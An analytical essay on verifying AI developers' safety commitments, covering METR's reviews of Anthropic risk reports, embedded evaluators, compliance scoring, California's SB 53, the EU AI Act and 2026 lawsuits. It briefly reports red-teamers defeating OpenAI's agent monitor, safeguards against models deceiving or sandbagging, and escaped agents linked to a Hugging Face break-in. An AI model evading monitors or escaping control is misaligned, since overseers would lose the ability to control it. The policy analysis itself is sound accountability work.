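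On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. This should make the next review compulsory if the report is heavily redacted. But in the policy, "highly capable" describes individual models, and Anthropic based its declaration on its overall pace and on models it expected to have later, so it could argue that no model in the next report has crossed the threshold. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review anyway before 14 February 2027, six months after the August report.

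Anthropic also promises, as it did in its October 2024 policy, to commission a third-party check of its procedures roughly once a year. It doesn't promise to publish the result. Its public log of policy updates mentioned no such review between October 2024 and the end of April 2026, so outsiders can't tell from the log whether the company kept this promise. The reviewer would check only procedure, such as whether a Risk Report appeared on time and whether the Trust got its briefings, so the company could pass even if every conclusion in the report was wrong.

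### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in 2026 even though the policy didn't require it. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The claim could still be true, but a developer that says the risk is very low should have to show it.

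METR published its review on 8 May, about three months after Anthropic released the model. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could check whether METR had softened its criticism after hearing from Anthropic. The unfavorable finding led to a better-argued report, which is useful, but nobody had to withdraw or delay a model.

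*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one of two reviews of the August report. It covers the section where Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. Reviewers who work only from a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but not facts that the company left out of both versions.

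METR reviewed the section on automated research in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October, it had scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It didn't request or get access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic withheld a few items because it considered them too sensitive.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, and it depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. For example, if a model progresses from grade 10 to grade 11 problems in one year and to grade 12 problems in the next, someone has to decide whether the second step was as big as the first. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 under different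 assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

METR therefore looked for other evidence. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. In informal polls, staff guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

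METR and Anthropic disagreed partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR said the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described an overall speedup above 2 as plausible, but said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Nobody can measure the speedup precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether the pace has doubled.

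METR still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk, even if they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' work, writing in a post quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its review. The review may have prompted this, or Anthropic may have already planned it, since it had promised on the day of the review to report where it stood.

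Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are. Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up. He may well be right, but Brinsa identifies him as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he also helps decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Someone without that role, such as a trustee, would be better placed to approve the cuts.

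A second reviewer could also read the hidden evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would reveal nothing useful to a competitor. Anthropic's policy lets it divide a report among several reviewers as long as each part has at least one, so extra reviewers may not provide a second opinion on any part. Zvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

METR had fewer problems of this kind in a pilot earlier in the year, when it assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Reviewing four companies together also helps a judge by showing what is normal. If one company's monitoring has a gap that the other three have closed, the gap may be due to carelessness rather than an unsolved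 problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced 33 days later that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

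These terms are much better than the earlier ones METR agreed to for the autumn reviews. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from the embedded work, so its heavy redactions don't breach the new promise. Much of what METR wanted to publish in November probably concerned the pace of research more than architecture or customers. If a similar assessment appears under the new terms, a judge can check whether that kind of evidence has been redacted, which would mean Anthropic had stretched a narrow exception.

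Embedded evaluators can notice things that nobody thought to report. An evaluator with access to the systems might have found the contractor chats by checking which traffic went through the filters, whereas someone relying on reports would have had to wait for Anthropic to mention them. This access is also a security risk. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

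Making reviewers independent is harder than giving them access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free access and model usage from the companies. A developer could hurt METR by withdrawing these, but with that much money METR can risk a disagreement. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may still become reluctant to embarrass them, and an evaluator may hope for a job at the company later. Limiting evaluators to a fixed term and requiring them to wait a year before joining the developer would reduce both problems.

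Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also listed SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a large partnership to sell Claude to businesses. Accenture therefore has more to lose than METR by annoying Anthropic, so its findings deserve some weight, but less than METR's where both have seen the same evidence.

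OpenAI has acted on its side of the promise mainly through the four-month Apollo team described earlier. It also let one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking the system that monitors its agents for misbehaviour. They reported several new vulnerabilities in October, much as a METR employee had done at Anthropic in March. Such an attack is a narrow test, but its result is hard to dispute because it shows whether the attacker got past the monitor. A judge should ask each company to set a date for fixing the vulnerabilities and then to have the attack repeated.

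### Scoring sixteen companies from public documents

Most developers have no embedded evaluators, so outsiders have to judge them on what they publish. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and marking AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public record. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

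The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A score of zero doesn't mean that a company had no security for its weights.

The security commitment included limiting access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. A grader turns this into a question, decides what evidence would answer it, and searches the company's policies, model documentation and announcements. A statement like "We take security seriously" doesn't answer the question, and if the grader finds nothing else, the company gets a zero. Here is how four invented companies would score.

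| Company | What it does | What it publishes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby | Limits access | An auditor's summary | 1 |
| Brill | Limits access | Nothing | 0 |
| Corran | Lets any engineer copy the weights | Nothing | 0 |
| Denholm | Limited access once, then let the controls lapse | Its old description | 1 |

Brill's complaint is fair. Suppose half of all companies limit access properly, 40% of those publish proof, and none of the others can. Out of 100 companies, 20 score one and 80 score zero, but 30 of those 80 limit access properly and, like Brill, haven't published proof. More than a third of the zeros are therefore wrong as descriptions of what companies do. If publishing proof were normal and 90% of the careful companies did it, only 5 of the 55 zeros would be wrong.

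Giving a company zero for silence is fair if the score measures whether the public can verify a promise, but often unfair if it measures whether the company kept it. If the company promised to publish something, such as a model's limitations, silence breaks the promise. Security is different because publishing some details would help thieves. But Brill could let an auditor confirm that fewer than 50 people have access, without telling anyone how the controls work. Since this is cheap and safe, Brill's silence should count against it a little.

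The error in Denholm is the more dangerous one. In late 2025, a grader working from public documents would probably have given Anthropic full marks for filtering requests about biological weapons, even though the filters were off for contractors. Graders can reduce this problem by giving the top mark only when someone outside the company has recently checked the claim.

Reviewers can also separate missing evidence from evidence of failure and publish a range of scores. If a company has clearly met 9 of 20 items and clearly failed 3, with no evidence on the other 8, its score is between 45% and 85%. The width of the range reflects how much the company hasn't disclosed, and the company can narrow it by publishing more.

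### Grades and head counts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company got above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people, for the second edition in a row.

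Experts can notice that a long document contains nothing useful, which a checklist might miss. But they grade companies against what they think is adequate, not against what the companies promised. A company that promised nothing and did nothing would deserve an F without having broken a commitment, and one that promised a great deal and delivered half of it might get a C+. The Index can therefore help find evidence about whether a company kept a commitment, but the grade alone doesn't show whether it did.

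The Seoul commitments look much easier to score because the signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and a reviewer can check whether each one did. METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published policies by March 2025.

But the count depends on what qualifies as a framework. The companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would keep their models below them. On 10 February 2025, xAI published a draft that applied only to models it wasn't yet developing, and said it would have a revised version within three months. It didn't publish the finished framework until August. A grader who only checked for a document would have marked xAI as on time, while one who read the draft could have marked it six months late.

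## When the law holds a developer to its own framework

Reviewers and graders can embarrass a developer but can't fine it. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine developers under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. The law requires developers to write their own safety rules and penalises them for breaking those rules, but it doesn't specify how safe a model must be.

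### How SB 53 works

The law's main duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

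The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security for model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

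The company can change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the new text can be weaker than the old one. A company might argue that it could weaken a rule on 1 June, release a model on 5 June and wait until 1 July to publish the new rule. Anthropic's RSP is stricter on this point because it requires Anthropic to publish each version by the day it takes effect.

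A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false or misleading statements about compliance. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a safeguard missing for two months might count as one violation or as many.

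Legislators also added an exception for a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework might therefore escape a penalty for claiming that it complied but still owe one for not complying.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A watchdog can complain to him but can't force a court to rule. He may also hear from employees, because the law protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation. Companies can redact what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator can later check what they removed.

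### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The disputed clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability. These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, not to prevent misuse by customers. The Midas Project read the clause to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the safeguards, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

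OpenAI said the clause required the safeguards only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

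Even if OpenAI read the clause correctly, it still had to judge the model's autonomy, and it admitted that it had no definitive way to do so. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI responded more cautiously to similar uncertainty about cybersecurity. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High cyber threshold, but it applied the High cyber safeguards anyway. It had no definitive evidence about autonomy either, yet it concluded that it didn't need the extra safeguards. Its indirect tests gave it some reason for this, but equal caution would have led it to add them.

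Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored SB 53, thought the clause was clear. If a court found it ambiguous, the court would have to decide which side should benefit. Courts often read an unclear contract term against whoever wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. They are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. The contract approach seems better suited to SB 53, because the developer chose the words and could have changed them at any time.

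The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to its framework and published its reasons before the release, there would have been little to dispute. A useful test is whether someone who read the framework carefully a week before the release would have known about the condition. Internal records would also help. The autonomy requirement was probably the staff's honest reading of the clause if they had planned around it for months, but it looks more like an excuse if the idea first appeared in the week of the release.

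The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No court has ruled on the complaint.

### Three releases without risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under it, the company gives each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and the Midas Project complained again.

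OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project says this older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so it doesn't fill that gap.

This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on interpretation, since anyone can check whether a safety report lists a tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results of assessments under its framework. A court might treat the missing cyber tier as a minor violation because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. It would have less reason to be lenient about the missing loss-of-control tier after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

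Having two documents also makes it hard to tell which promises are legally binding. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) in July that the models involved in the break-in seemed to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards before development continues. If SB 53 still covers that framework, OpenAI may have broken the law by continuing to develop a model it had never released. If the law covers only the newer document, the duty to halt may again be voluntary. OpenAI says the newer document applies "relevant parts" of its wider approach to specific regulatory obligations, which doesn't settle whether the older framework is still binding. A developer with two frameworks should state in each one whether it is the legally binding text.

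The break-in didn't trigger any of SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack caused neither. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. These changes would fix much of the reporting problem, but the state would still judge a company's safeguards against the company's own framework.

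### The EU's standard and its year of good faith

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

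A company that follows the Code's safety chapter writes a framework with risk tiers and reports on its models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The four categories in OpenAI's newer framework match the four risks the Code singles out, so OpenAI probably wrote the document partly for European regulators. It may also have sent them the missing tiers, but that wouldn't meet California's requirement that the public see a summary of the results.

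Under SB 53, California judges a company's safeguards against the company's own framework. The EU's AI Act imposes a separate duty to assess and reduce risk, and the framework is evidence of whether the company has met it. A company that fully followed a weak framework could therefore comply with this part of SB 53 but still break the AI Act.

The Commission gave the Code's signatories an allowance for the first year. If a company hadn't fully implemented the Code, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it comply rather than accuse it of breaking its commitments. The allowance ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with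 $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The allowance was less generous than it seems, because the Commission couldn't have fined anyone during that year. It probably helped most by persuading companies to sign before they were ready to comply in full. Companies also got it much more easily than carmakers got their suspension in 1973, because the Commission presumed every signatory's good faith, while Ruckelshaus had investigated each company's. But it was a reasonable way to introduce a standard in stages, because it had a fixed end and a serious penalty afterwards. A judge should be stricter about a gap in September 2026 than about the same gap in July. Of the three OpenAI releases without published tiers, only Astra came after the allowance ended.

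### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent office can compare successive releases, while a prosecutor usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. Developers must also report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

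New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer omitted a required assessment for three models in a row, and each omission counted separately, it could owe up to $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. Neither sum would worry a large developer much. But the higher fine for repeat violations gives a judge a reason to keep a record for each company, because a third omission is harder to explain as a mistake.

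Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The audits matter more than the size of the fines, because outsiders have so far had to base their complaints mainly on published reports. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check both whether the company had described a safeguard and whether it was running. An audit would have been a good opportunity to find the gap in Anthropic's filters on contractors' chats.

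Congress could still override the state laws. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and Calvin says a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have displaced significant parts of state law.

### A reason to write less

When the law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, the developer has a reason to promise less in it. Suppose an outside team finds a way around a model's filters after 30 hours of attempts, and the company releases the model anyway. Whether the company has violated its framework depends on the framework's wording.

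| Promise in the framework | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "We will not release a model until an outside team has failed for 100 hours to defeat its filters" | Clear breach |
| "We will have outside experts test our filters before release" | Kept |
| "We apply safeguards appropriate to the risk" | Hard to prove a breach |

The public faces the same risk in all three cases, but only the company that made the most useful promise is in clear trouble. OpenAI's missing tiers are a real example, since the Midas Project's complaint would have been much weaker if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control. A cautious lawyer who read that complaint might advise other companies to leave tiers out of their frameworks.

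The fines alone probably aren't large enough to have this effect. If a company has a 20% chance of breaking a promise, and the Attorney General would sue over half of such breaches, the expected fine is at most

0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

A large developer can ignore that. It is more likely to worry about bad publicity and having to hand over internal documents. Vague wording doesn't fully protect it from those either, since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose partly because OpenAI's wording was unclear.

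Minimum content requirements limit the problem somewhat. SB 53 penalises a framework that doesn't cover all ten topics, so a company can't leave out internal use. But it might satisfy the law with a very general description of its approach. The EU's rules are stronger here because the Code specifies more of what a framework must contain, and a vague framework doesn't reduce the company's duty under the AI Act.

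Audits could help more if auditors report which promises they couldn't test. If a framework has 40 promises and an auditor can test only 25, publishing that number would show readers that the other 15 are too vague to test. But if auditors report only breaches, a company with no testable promises would get a perfect result.

### Anthropic's legal framework and its voluntary one

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal document for SB 53 and other regulations. It said the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic's earlier endorsement of the bill had given readers good reason to expect that the law would apply to the RSP. The endorsement said that the law would make developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, and gave the RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise.

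In the same announcement, Anthropic said the law ensured that developers couldn't quietly abandon these transparency practices. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from the RSP. It did so publicly and explained its reasons at length, but by its own account of the two documents, SB 53 didn't require it to justify the change.

Separating the documents has an advantage. If every sentence in the RSP could lead to a penalty, Anthropic's lawyers would have a reason to remove the most ambitious ones. A voluntary policy can go beyond the law, and the company can revise it quickly when it learns something. According to Zvi, Amodei similarly defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

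But the arrangement also lets Anthropic take public credit for the more ambitious RSP while being legally bound only by its compliance framework. Calvin says the framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. If he is right, Anthropic has left one of the most important subjects to its voluntary policy. SB 53 does require the framework to describe how the company manages risks from internal use. A sentence such as "we assess each model before wide internal use" might be enough, though the Attorney General could argue that Anthropic must then do what it describes.

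A judge can compare the RSP with the compliance framework by listing every promise in the RSP that uses "will" and checking whether the framework contains the same promise. If a promise is missing from the framework or worded more softly there, Anthropic has made that promise to the public but not to the state.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. That rule isn't limited to statements about the framework the law requires, so it can cover statements about the RSP. Anthropic can break a voluntary promise without a penalty under SB 53, but it might face one if it then claimed to have kept the promise.

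The contractors' chats would be a good test of both rules, because the filters stayed off for more than three months after SB 53 took effect. A judge should check whether the compliance framework described the filters as covering all use or allowed an exception for trusted users. If Anthropic said during those months that the filters covered everyone, its defence would depend on whether it believed this in good faith and whether the belief was reasonable, and the belief would be hard to call reasonable if nobody had checked that it was true.

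### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two lawsuits that month tested a different approach by relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so a developer that followed its own framework could still lose such a case.

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the year's break-ins and the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The plaintiffs use these statements as evidence that the companies knew of the danger, not that they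 broke a published commitment. Using them this way could discourage executives from speaking frankly about risk.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, relies more directly on what the company told the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint's first page lists unfair competition and public nuisance as the legal grounds, but not SB 53.

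Bonta is therefore relying on a published description of OpenAI's safety practices more than on an if-then promise. Vague wording gives a developer less protection against this kind of claim, because a general reassurance can still mislead people. A developer might respond by improving its oversight or by saying less about it. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges, which could cost it far more than a $1 million penalty.

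The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. If so, that may help OpenAI against the charge that it was unusually careless. It doesn't answer the charge of deception, because whether OpenAI's claim of constant oversight was true doesn't depend on what other companies did.
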